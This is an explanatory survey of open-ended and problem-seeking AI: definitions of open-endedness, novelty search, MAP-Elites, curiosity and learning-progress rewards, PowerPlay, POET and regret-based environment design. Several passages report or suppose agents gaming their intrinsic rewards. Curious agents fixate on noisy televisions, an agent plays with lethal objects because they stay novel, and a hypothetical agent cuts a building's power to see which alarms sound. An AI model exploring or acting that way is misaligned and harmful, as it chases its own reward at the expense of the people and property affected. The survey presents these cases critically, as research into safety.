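# Open-ended, problem-seeking AI and the limits that keep it safe

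## What open-ended and problem-seeking AI means

An open-ended AI system is built to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no fixed final goal. These things, called artifacts, may be designs, programs, proofs, skills, practice tasks or whole new agents. Many of these systems are also problem-seeking, meaning they generate or choose the problems they work on. In most machine learning, by contrast, a person writes down one objective, and a program adjusts a model's parameters until the score on that objective stops improving.

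A cook who wants to make the best possible lasagne can use directed search, varying the cheese and the oven time, asking ten tasters to mark each attempt, and stopping when the marks stop rising. A cook who wants to keep inventing dishes worth eating is doing open-ended search, which has no such stopping point. A failed sauce may turn out two years later to be the start of a good soup, which tasters could not have known when they marked it on the first day. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) drew the contrast in these terms and gave an example from AI research. For many years researchers could not tell how much potential deep neural networks had, which is a reason for a field to keep many unproven ideas alive at once.

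### From artificial life to language-model agents

Biological evolution is the model for open-ended search. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes life on Earth as the output of a single run of a single algorithm, which has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Researchers in artificial life have tried to reproduce that behaviour in software. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves, mutated, and competed for processor time and memory. Ray supplied one ancestor, a program that only copied itself. He reported that parasitism, immunity, cooperation and cheating all arose from it spontaneously (Ray, 1995). The programs kept developing ways to exploit each other, he told the University of Delaware magazine *Messenger*. One cheated by accepting processor time from a cooperating group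 and never passing it on.

The open-endedness of such worlds proved hard to measure. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced activity statistics to measure it, and a simulated world called Geb later met their highest standard. Yet Stanley and colleagues admitted that anyone watching these worlds could see creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, and not much else.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley then separated the idea from simulated worlds. Their 2008 method, novelty search, drops the objective and favours candidates that behave least like earlier ones. In a simulator of two-legged robots, it produced walking gaits that were on average significantly better than those from a search that rewarded good walking directly. Stanley and colleagues explained that this can happen because a search that rewards only improvement throws away steps that do not yet help, such as a precursor to wings.

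In 2019 Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which he hoped would produce general AI by learning the design of neural networks, learning the learning methods themselves, and generating their own training tasks. POET, a system from the same year, made some progress on generating tasks. It evolved obstacle courses alongside the agents that had to cross them, and moved agents between courses. Some agents crossed courses that direct training could not solve.

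These searches had no good way to tell which novelties people would care about. Language models offered a rough way because they are trained on a vast amount of human writing. They can vary an existing program or task and judge whether the result looks interesting. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the video game Minecraft, used a language model to propose its next tasks and saved the working skills in a library. By mid-2025, Air Street Press's *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) had reported a talk in which Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind pointed to systems that write research papers and rewrite their own code.

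### The definition in words and symbols

For most of this history, "open-ended" had no agreed meaning. Much recent work starts from the definition that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues gave in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They used it to argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim. By this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if and only if the successive artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer.

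Suppose a system produces artifacts one after another, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An observer, who may be a person or a program, has seen the first t of them and uses what they have in common to predict a later one, number T. A loss function measures how far off the prediction is. Write L(t, T) for the expected loss on artifact T after seeing t artifacts, where "expected" means averaged over any randomness in the system. The two conditions are then:

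*Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

*Learnability:* for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Artifacts are novel if, for an observer who stops learning at some point t, each one is eventually followed by another that is harder to predict. They are learnable if, for an observer who keeps studying them, each additional artifact makes later ones easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. Somebody who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the papers in order would help them predict each next one.

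As a toy example, let the loss be the distance between the two numbers, L(t, T) = T − t. After seeing ten artifacts, the observer has a loss of 1 on number 11, 10 on number 20, and 90 on number 100. Novelty holds because, for any T, the loss at T′ = T + 1 is larger by 1. Learnability holds because T − t′ is smaller than T − t whenever t′ is larger than t. For example, seeing five more artifacts cuts the loss on number 20 from 10 to 5. An observer who keeps up always has a loss of 1 on the next artifact, but if the observer stops looking, the loss grows by 1 with each new artifact.

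The conditions require only that the loss keep rising, however slightly. Both would still hold if the toy formula were L(t, T) = 1 − 1/(T − t + 1), although the loss would never reach 1 and its increases would shrink towards zero. A system could therefore satisfy the definition even if its surprises grew by amounts too small for anyone to notice.

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on two television sets. The first shows uniform random noise. An observer's predictions improve until it learns that every pattern is equally likely. However, no future frame is harder to predict than any other, so the set does not meet the novelty condition. The second also shows noise, and a remote control occasionally switches it to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may be a surprise, but the set does not meet the learnability condition, because watching earlier channels does not help a viewer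 predict the next one. In practice, agents that seek out surprise can get stuck watching such noise.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable behaviour without becoming better at anything. Their own definition uses a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. For each level of reward, they define the bit-equivalent as the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that earns that much on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time.

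A fixed menu of 1,000 actions fails this test because about ten bits are enough to name any one action, however long the agent runs. One example that passes is like an endless row of switches, each with an unknown value that is more often negative than positive. The agent may turn on any finite number of them, and to earn more it has to learn about more switches. An agent that considers only the first hundred soon runs out of useful things to learn, while one that expands the set it considers at the right pace does not. So far the definition covers only bandits, where actions don't change the environment, so it can't yet be applied to an agent that writes code or runs experiments. For such systems, the definition from Hughes and colleagues is still more usable, as long as readers don't take "open-ended" to mean "improving".

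### Whose surprise, and for how long

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse always finds the designs new but cannot learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student. It is not open-ended for the mouse, or for a superintelligent alien who understands every design and is surprised by none.

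AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a real example. During training it kept finding strategies that strong human players had not foreseen and could learn from. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in them. An average player would eventually stop learning from them because the moves would become too strange to imitate.

Stanley and colleagues had made a similar point with bicycle gears, which look like an innovation only in a world that has hills and people who want to climb them. The newer definition puts this kind of judgement into the loss function, which specifies the features of an artifact that the observer tries to predict. For example, a reader of research papers attends to the methods and ignores the font. To prevent cheating, the observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system. Once the observer and the loss are fixed, whether a system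 is open-ended is a factual question that an experiment can test, for instance by asking people to predict what the system will produce next.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), a position paper, adopts the definition because it ties risks to a particular observer, and notes that it excludes systems whose output is unintelligible. This exclusion is awkward for safety, because a system that humans can no longer understand stops being open-ended for them just when it may have become more dangerous. The definition also does not cover harm, so it takes a further argument to show that a system that is hard to predict is also unpredictably harmful.

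Open-endedness also depends on time, since real observers watch for only a limited period. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if the two conditions hold up to some horizon, and infinitely open-ended if they hold over any horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with billions of task variants. New abilities kept appearing for about a month of training, then began to level off because the tasks and the agent's neural network were limited in richness. The observer's memory can also set the horizon. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will find them both new and learnable until the early ones start to fade from memory. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule.

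The unlimited version covers every future artifact, so no finite run can confirm it. But an experimenter can report how many days a system stayed open-ended for a specified observer and loss.

### Three levels of incentives

The definition describes a system's output. Steering that output is a separate problem, which Ecoffet and colleagues divide into three levels. The first is the ideal objective, which is what the designer really wants, including that nobody is harmed. The second is the explicit incentives, the pressures the designer writes into the search. If the search produces agents that can learn, their own incentives are the third level.

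In directed search, the explicit incentive closely matches what the designer wants. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer can't translate the goal into an incentive so directly. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the explicit incentive as a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces will lead to something the designer wants. For example, a restaurant owner who wants good food might pay the cooks for every dish that customers have never seen before. The owner is betting that novelty will bring quality, but the cooks may come to enjoy shocking people.

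The paper's main example is biological evolution, which it analyses as if somebody had started it to obtain beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no visible connection with intelligence, let alone benevolence, yet human intelligence appeared. Humans, however, do not spend their lives maximizing their number of descendants. They have desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that served as proxies for reproduction among their ancestors but are now less closely tied to it. The paper points out that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and that contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

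A designer in evolution's position directly controls only the middle level, the rules of survival and the surroundings. If the agents turn out to want the wrong things, the designer can change that level, but the change affects what the agents want only after many generations of competition. The rules may also reward something other than what the designer hoped for, and the agents may acquire wants that fit the rules during training but stop fitting them once conditions change.

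Attempts to steer living things have both succeeded and failed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations. People released cane toads in Australia to deal with another problem, but the toads didn't solve it and did great ecological damage. The fox breeders could repeatedly select for tameness, which brought their work close to directed search. The people who released the toads intervened once, and the ecosystem then changed without their direction. If that difference explains the outcomes, a designer gains control by making the search less open-ended.

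Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in the slippage. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from humans breaking free of evolution's incentive, so a designer might even want agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that made them. This challenges any plan to align an AI's incentives with human ones and keep them aligned. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because the people who judge evolution's outcome to be good are its products, while an AI designer would be the one whose purposes the products had abandoned. The argument also rests on a single run of evolution.

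### Open-endedness, problem-setting and action

Open-endedness, setting one's own problems and acting in the world are separate properties, though discussions of these systems often run them together. Air Street Press' account of the 2025 talk, for instance, moves directly from open-endedness to AI that defines problems as well as solving them. A system acts in the world if what it does has effects outside an isolated computing environment (a sandbox) before a person has looked at it. AlphaGo was open-ended for expert players, but people had chosen the game and every move stayed on the board. An AI-generating algorithm whose aim was to pass a Turing test could invent all its own exercises without being open-ended, since it could stop on the day it passed. A warehouse robot acts in the world but doesn't need either of the other properties. Lasting novelty does not amount to agency either.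 *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on what makes something an agent, treats it as evidence that novelty persists and requires several other signs before anything counts as an agent.

Recent systems combine the properties in different ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps producing new agents by rewriting its own code and testing the results on software-engineering benchmarks, but people supply the problems. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues explicitly that the method meets Hughes and colleagues' definition, though its purpose was fixed from the start. Problem-setting is central to *DAEDALUS* (2026), in which an agent builds up its memory from tasks it has generated itself. Whether this process is open-ended depends on whether the agent keeps generating new tasks.

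Station is a research environment in which typically six language-model agents run experiments and publish papers for one another. It is a mixed case because people give the agents a main research question, but the agents choose their own directions within it. A supervising agent holds them to their choice for a minimum period. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave Station questions from three published papers, withheld the findings, and counted how many of them the agents recovered. Station recovered 62.7 per cent on average, against 15.4 per cent for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one central agent assigns the work.

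Du and Chung use "open-ended task" to mean a task with no clear measure of progress, which differs from how Hughes and colleagues use "open-ended". Each run ended after 300 rounds with a written report, and a score for rediscovery cannot show whether the agents would have kept producing new findings. Internet access was off throughout, but this restriction was part of the set-up, so an operator could lift it without changing how the agents choose problems.

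## Choosing what drives exploration

A search without a fixed goal still needs a rule for what to try next and what to keep. The designer might reward artifacts that differ from earlier ones, or keep the best artifact of each kind. An agent that learns by acting can be rewarded for finding outcomes it failed to predict, or for getting better at predicting. More recently, designers have used language models to pick out ideas that look interesting. All of these rules are explicit incentives, and therefore bets, in Ecoffet and colleagues' sense.

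### Novelty search

To use novelty search, the designer chooses how to describe behaviour (for a robot, perhaps the place where it ends up) and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of a candidate x is then its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were very novel when they appeared. If k is 3 and the nearest neighbours lie at distances 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is 3. The most novel candidates become parents of the next generation. Any candidate whose novelty is above a set threshold also enters the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to areas it has already explored.

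Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes, where simulated robots had a fixed time to reach a goal. The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal. A robot that drove into one scored well on closeness but had to move away from the goal before it could do better. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. Lehman and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm each time and changed only what it rewarded. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and choosing parents at random succeeded in 4. Rewarding new finishing positions succeeded in 39, even though the novelty score contained no information about the goal's location. In the easier maze, closeness and novelty both succeeded every time, but novelty needed about 18,000 trials on average and closeness about 56,000.

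They then removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into an empty plain. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, and rewarding closeness succeeded in 2. A robot could always finish somewhere new by heading off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search therefore depended on the walls to block most easy kinds of novelty. An agent that writes programs is probably more like the robot on the plain, because it can produce endless programs that differ in ways nobody cares about.

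Lehman and Stanley tested a more detailed description of behaviour by recording the robot's position 200 times in each trial, so that 400 numbers described each behaviour. The search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They suggested that it stayed fast because their algorithm starts with small neural networks and adds to them gradually, so it tries simple, regular paths before chaotic ones.

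Harder mazes reduce novelty search's advantage. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 runs on the hard maze, 39 on a very hard one and 24 on an extremely hard one. Researchers also dispute what the original experiment proved. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports that a search can solve deceptive problems without explicitly rewarding diversity if the designer splits the objective into many smaller ones. With four objectives, for example, the reward a robot collects in each quarter of the maze counts separately. A selection method that works through such objectives one at a time did better as their number grew, and with 16 or 64 of them it outperformed MAP-Elites, a method that deliberately maintains diversity.

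This result counts against the claim that objectives in general are the problem, since Lehman and Stanley compared novelty with only one, misleading objective. But rewarding each region of the maze separately also protects robots that do well in out-of-the-way regions, so it encourages some diversity, as novelty search does. Researchers still use these mazes. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) searches two maze tasks together and describes each behaviour by its finishing position alone. It is much less obvious how to measure the distance between two research papers than between two finishing positions.

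### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search gives a robot that falls over in an unusual way as much credit as one that does something useful. Quality-diversity search looks for the best artifact in each of many categories. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described an algorithm of this type called MAP-Elites, and used the design of fast robots as an example. It works as follows:

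1. The user picks a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features that should vary, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, for example one for tall, light robots.
2. The program generates some random designs, measures their speed, height and weight, and puts each one in the cell where it belongs. If several belong in the same cell, only the fastest stays.
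3. The program picks an occupied cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy of the design in it.
4. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's own features, which may not be the cell its parent came from.
5. If that cell is empty, or its occupant is slower, the copy moves in. Otherwise the program discards the copy. It then goes back to step 3.

In MAP-Elites, a modified copy of a design enters the cell for its own features if that cell is empty or holds a design that performs worse. Suppose a tall robot that moves at 2 metres per second has a short, heavy offspring that moves at 1.2. The offspring would lose if all robots competed on speed alone, but MAP-Elites compares it only with other short, heavy robots and keeps it if the best of those moves at 0.9. Its descendants may later be tall again and faster than the original robot.

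Mouret and Clune point to an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better designs for each cell than separate searches did. They also claim that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall design than methods that look only for the single best one. However, they released the paper as an early draft and warned that the data were preliminary and that they would redo all the experiments.

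The main weakness is that the user has to know in advance which differences are worth keeping. If a robot with wheels and a robot with legs have the same height and weight, they share a cell, and the search discards the slower one. Each added feature also multiplies the number of cells to fill. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. A fixed grid also gives the search an end point, because no new design can enter once every reachable cell holds its best possible one.

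### Surprise and the noise trap

Novelty search and MAP-Elites evaluate finished candidates. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. If the task itself rarely gives a reward, the designer can add an intrinsic reward at every step. One natural choice is to reward surprise, measured by how wrong the agent's prediction of what happens next turns out to be.

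The difficulty is that some things are unpredictable and also unimportant. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will go on making errors about the leaves and may watch them indefinitely. Their curiosity module contains a neural network that looks at two successive views and guesses which action the agent took in between. This network learns to extract only the features that help with the guess, and the leaves don't help. Another network predicts those features for the next view. If s′ is the next view, φ(s′) its actual features, φ̂(s′) the predicted ones and η a scaling factor, the reward is:

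r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom, where the only outside reward came from finding a vest. With the vest at least 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned the task, while an agent with the module learned it completely. At 350 steps, the agent with the module succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, and one that used a version predicting raw pixels never did. (Their plots show three runs per method, so this probably means two out of three.) When they covered 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise in the 270-step task, the agent with the module still achieved a perfect score, but the one with the pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise.

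In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level, and learned to dodge and kill enemies on the way. It got no further than a pit that can only be jumped with an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent kept dying there before it saw anything new, so it had no signal that there was anything beyond the pit.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, published the following year, a partly overlapping team tested curiosity alone in 54 environments (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Agents with the module's type of features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games. The team's explanation was that game designers place new sights along the path to success, so an agent that looks for novelty follows much of that path. In some games the curious agent did worse than the random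 one.

The team then built the television that earlier writers had only imagined, putting it in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The module's filter fails here because the agent's own action causes the noise, so the filter treats it as relevant. The agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, though some eventually did.

Prediction errors have several causes. An agent may have seen too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or capacity, or the training process may have failed to find a good predictor. Only a shortage of similar cases means that a situation is new. Random network distillation tries to isolate that cause by giving the agent a prediction problem that always has a definite answer. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a neural network f with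 random weights and never trained it. They trained a second network, f̂, to copy its output on everything the agent saw. With x for the current observation and θ for the weights of the copying network, the reward is:

i = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

The error is small on observations like those f̂ has been trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are hard to find, an agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points. The average human scores 4,753, and the same learning algorithm without a bonus scored 2,497. An agent rewarded for errors about the next observation scored only 400. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so this agent could never predict which side of a doorway it would be on, and it ended up moving back and forth between the two rooms.

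The method still didn't get the agent to plan far ahead. Finishing the first level of the game requires saving two keys for the last doors instead of using them on nearer ones, and the bonus was too small to make that worthwhile. The method doesn't fully avoid the noise trap either. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent with random network distillation spent more time watching a noisy television than a modified version with a memory for past surprises did. Of the curious agents in that test, only the modified one beat the plain baseline, by a moderate margin. Static probably still attracts the agent because each frame is a new image that f̂ hasn't been trained on, even though f gives a definite output for it.

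### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber had run into the problem of noise much earlier. In 1990 he rewarded a curious system for its prediction errors, and in 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in the predictions. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, put the idea in terms of data compression. An observer that finds a pattern in its past observations can store them in fewer bits, and the saving is its reward:

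reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

He therefore calls data interesting to the extent that the observer is currently getting better at compressing them. An agent sitting in the dark soon has nothing left to learn, so it gets no reward. An agent watching white noise gets none either, because the noise is unpredictable and no amount of study helps the agent compress it.

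Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan worked on the same idea for robots. The survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarizes their classification, in which one type of intrinsic reward is proportional to the improvement in a robot's predictions. In its simplest form:

learning progress = average error some time ago − average error now

Suppose an agent can spend its time on a screen of random noise, a task it has mastered or a task it can learn. On the learnable task, its error falls by 0.1 in each of five sessions. The table shows the total rewards over the five sessions, with surprise measured as the error at the start of each session.

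| Activity | Error | Total reward for surprise | Total reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | stays at 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Mastered task | stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable task | falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximizes surprise chooses the noise and never leaves it. Without the screen, it would choose the learnable task, but it would stay there even after its error stopped falling at 0.3, because the remaining error would still earn it a reward. An agent that maximizes learning progress chooses the learnable task from the start. When the error stops falling, its reward drops to zero, so it has a reason to look for something else.

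In practice, the agent has to estimate these errors from samples. If its measured error on the noise is 1.05 in one session and 0.95 in the next, it will register progress of 0.1, as much as it makes on the learnable task. Averaging over more samples reduces this false progress but takes time. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues, in their work on random networks, wrote that the existing methods took a lot of computation and were hard to scale. A simpler defence is to count how often the agent has visited each state. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that counting reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds but isn't feasible when there are very many states.

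The best signal may also depend on the time scale. Oudeyer's review *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) suggests that novelty, surprise or prediction error may drive attention over very short periods, even if other mechanisms shape what a person learns over years.

### Asking a model what is interesting

Learning progress is no guide to whether something is worth learning. An agent that memorizes a telephone directory improves steadily, and there are more directories after that one. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model) to pick out tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. A simple rule of this type would give each task the weight:

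weight = learning progress × I

where I is 1 if the model judges the task interesting and 0 if it does not. For the directory, I would presumably be 0. The formula hides the difficult part inside I, since nobody has a satisfactory definition of "interesting" and *OMNI* leaves the judgement to the model.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the approach to tasks that the system invents. Given a few related tasks from the archive, a model proposes a new one and writes code for the environment where an agent will attempt it. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks in the archive and has a model judge whether the new one is interesting compared with them. This separate check is needed because the whole archive doesn't fit into the model's input, and because models are often better at judging ideas than producing them. Researchers do the same when they have an idea and then search the literature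 to check whether it is new.

An interestingness model can reject the directory, which none of the earlier signals can do reliably. But the search then inherits the tastes of the people who wrote the model's training data. A model trained only on papers written before deep neural networks had succeeded might well have judged those networks uninteresting. This is a serious weakness because the method is meant to find stepping stones whose value nobody can yet see.

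### Curiosity in language-model agents

Researchers have also brought the language of curiosity to the training of language models. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), a method from 2025, gives a model a bonus based on the perplexity of its own answers. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer was according to the model that wrote it. For an answer of n tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

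perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p₁ + … + log pₙ])

If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Another method, CoVo, combines a similar bonus with a reward for consistent reasoning.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents explore "stochastically", by varied sampling, and not out of curiosity. A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it remains the same function from input text to probabilities for the next token. Raising the randomness of its output, generating many answers and choosing the best, or retrieving documents changes how somebody samples from that function or what they feed into it, but does not improve the agent's model of the world.

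Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a new material. It could generate many hypotheses, test them in arbitrary order and add each failure to its notes. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the most informative one, revise its hypotheses and use them to choose the next experiment. They set four conditions for curiosity. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Its predictions must improve during the episode because of what it observes. It must choose actions partly for the improvement it expects from them, and the improvement must last after the observations have dropped out of the model's input. For its curiosity to be open-ended, the agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

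CDE and CoVo do not meet the first condition, because their signals concern the model's own output. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, keeps a growing library of skills that worked but has no part that scores its predictions. The AI Scientist, which writes research papers, and AlphaEvolve, which improves programs, work on problems that people have defined.

Amayuelas and colleagues see more promise in three systems. WorldLLM keeps a written list of hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it observes results. SENSEI trains a model of its world and explores where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change as the reward for its search. None of the three fully chooses its own subject, though AutoDiscovery comes closest, within datasets that people supply.

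The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes a test for each of the four conditions:

- Ask the agent to predict an outcome before it acts, and score the prediction.
- Give one agent a set of observations and withhold them from another, and check whether the informed agent's errors on new cases fall further.
- Offer actions that are about equally useful for the task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and should stop preferring it when the experimenter removes the intrinsic reward.
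- Clear the model's input but keep the agent's stored state, and then clear both. Accuracy should survive the loss of the input but not the loss of the stored state.

One objection is that a language model already learns within an episode, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its input. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy their first two conditions, but it doesn't by itself make the agent choose informative actions, and the improvement is lost once the input is gone. They cite a 2026 experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues, who trained a system to choose actions that maximize the learning progress of a language-model-style learner with fixed weights. The method worked only when the actions did not change the environment, so it doesn't cover most of what agents do.

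This dispute is partly about who may use a word, and Schmidhuber, whose work supplies much of the standard, co-wrote the paper. The paper also does not show that agents that meet the conditions discover more. WorldLLM reports that its method did best with plain prediction error as the reward, and that a version with learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

The distinction still helps in judging an experiment. A perplexity bonus rises whenever a model writes something improbable, whether or not it has learned anything about the world. Used alone, the bonus would be highest for gibberish, so the noise trap returns, with the model itself producing the noise.

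### What the signals leave out

None of these formulas has a term for harm. Novelty search in the maze scores a robot only on where it stops, so a robot that broke something on the way would get the same score as one that drove carefully to the same place. With MAP-Elites, a designer's attempt to account for safety can make things worse. Suppose a chemist uses it to look for effective drugs and makes toxicity one of the features in order to monitor it. The algorithm will then search for drugs to fill every cell along that feature, including the most toxic ones.

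Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for surprise in the game Montezuma's Revenge. Once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested that these dangerous states stayed novel because the agent had rarely reached them before.

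In the study of 54 environments, the agents usually avoided dying. According to Burda and colleagues, they did so because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. If an accident led somewhere unfamiliar instead, an agent with the same reward would have a reason to cause it.

Schmidhuber's framework assumes that better explanations of the past can only help, and he explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". An interestingness model could be somewhat safer. In *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model judges whether a task is worthwhile as well as novel, and it might not rate a dangerous task as worthwhile. That protection would come from the model's training and prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that curiosity should stay aligned with human interests, but none of their conditions requires this. An agent could meet all the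 conditions by cutting the power to a building to see which alarms go off.

A designer can add a term for harm, or set a pass mark that every artifact must meet. Suppose stacking blocks and opening valves in a chemical plant each offer learning progress of 0.5. If the designer subtracts an estimate of harm, say 0 for the blocks and 0.7 for the valves, the scores become 0.5 and −0.2, and the agent stacks blocks. But the agent needs the harm estimate before it touches a valve, and the more novel an action is, the less past experience there is to base that estimate on.

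## Letting a system set its own problems

If a person writes every practice problem for a system, those problems limit what it can learn. Problem-seeking systems generate their own, but most problems a program could write are trivial, impossible or meaningless. The designer therefore has to decide which problems the system keeps and how it checks its answers.

### PowerPlay: the simplest problem not yet solved

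In 2011 Schmidhuber described a system called PowerPlay. It searches for a new problem and a change to its own solver at the same time:

1. The system starts with a solver and a list of problems that the solver can already handle.
2. It goes through possible pairs of a new problem and a change to the solver, starting with the simplest.
3. It accepts a pair if the old solver fails on the new problem, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver still handles everything on the list.
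4. It adds the problem to the list, keeps the changed solver and returns to step 2.

In PowerPlay, a change that lets the solver add two-digit numbers is acceptable only if the solver can still add single digits. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, credit PowerPlay with an explicit criterion for what counts as new and valid. Applying the criterion takes more computation as problems accumulate, because after 1,000 accepted problems a change may have to pass 1,000 old tests. Like learning progress, the criterion also doesn't measure whether a problem matters, so a change that stores one more telephone number would pass.

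### POET: pairs of courses and agents

POET, the 2019 system that evolved obstacle courses for two-legged walkers, keeps a whole population of problems. Each course has its own agent:

1. Every agent trains on its own course for a while.
2. The program makes new courses by slightly altering existing ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
3. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current agents. Among the rest, it prefers those that differ most from earlier courses.
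4. At intervals, it tests agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The last step lets an agent escape a bad habit. In the original experiments, one walker had settled for shuffling over flat ground with a bent knee. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get across. When the upright walker returned to the flat course, it did better than the shuffler. More training on flat ground might never have produced that gait, since shuffling already worked there.

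PowerPlay has one solver that must retain every skill, while POET spreads skills over many agents, and no single agent has to cross every obstacle course. Cao and Yang point out that in both systems the designer still specifies most of what counts as new or solvable. POET's designers also chose the kinds of obstacle, so the system could make its courses harder but not create a different sort of problem.

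### Regret: problems that another agent can solve

POET needs a person to say how easy is too easy. Regret-based environment design replaces that judgement with a comparison. An agent's regret on a problem is the best score that any agent could achieve there minus the agent's own score. Nobody usually knows the best possible score, so PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent to estimate it:

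estimated regret = second agent's score − first agent's score

A generator builds the environments and receives this difference as its reward. The second agent tries to increase the difference and the first agent tries to reduce it. Take three mazes:

| Maze | Second agent | First agent | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight corridor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Long detour | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

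Rewarding the generator for regret leads it to build the detour, which the second agent has shown to be solvable. If the reward were only for the first agent's failure, the generator would wall off every goal. The regret estimate depends on the second agent, though. If both agents fail in a solvable maze, the difference between their scores is zero, so the generator gets no reward for building it.

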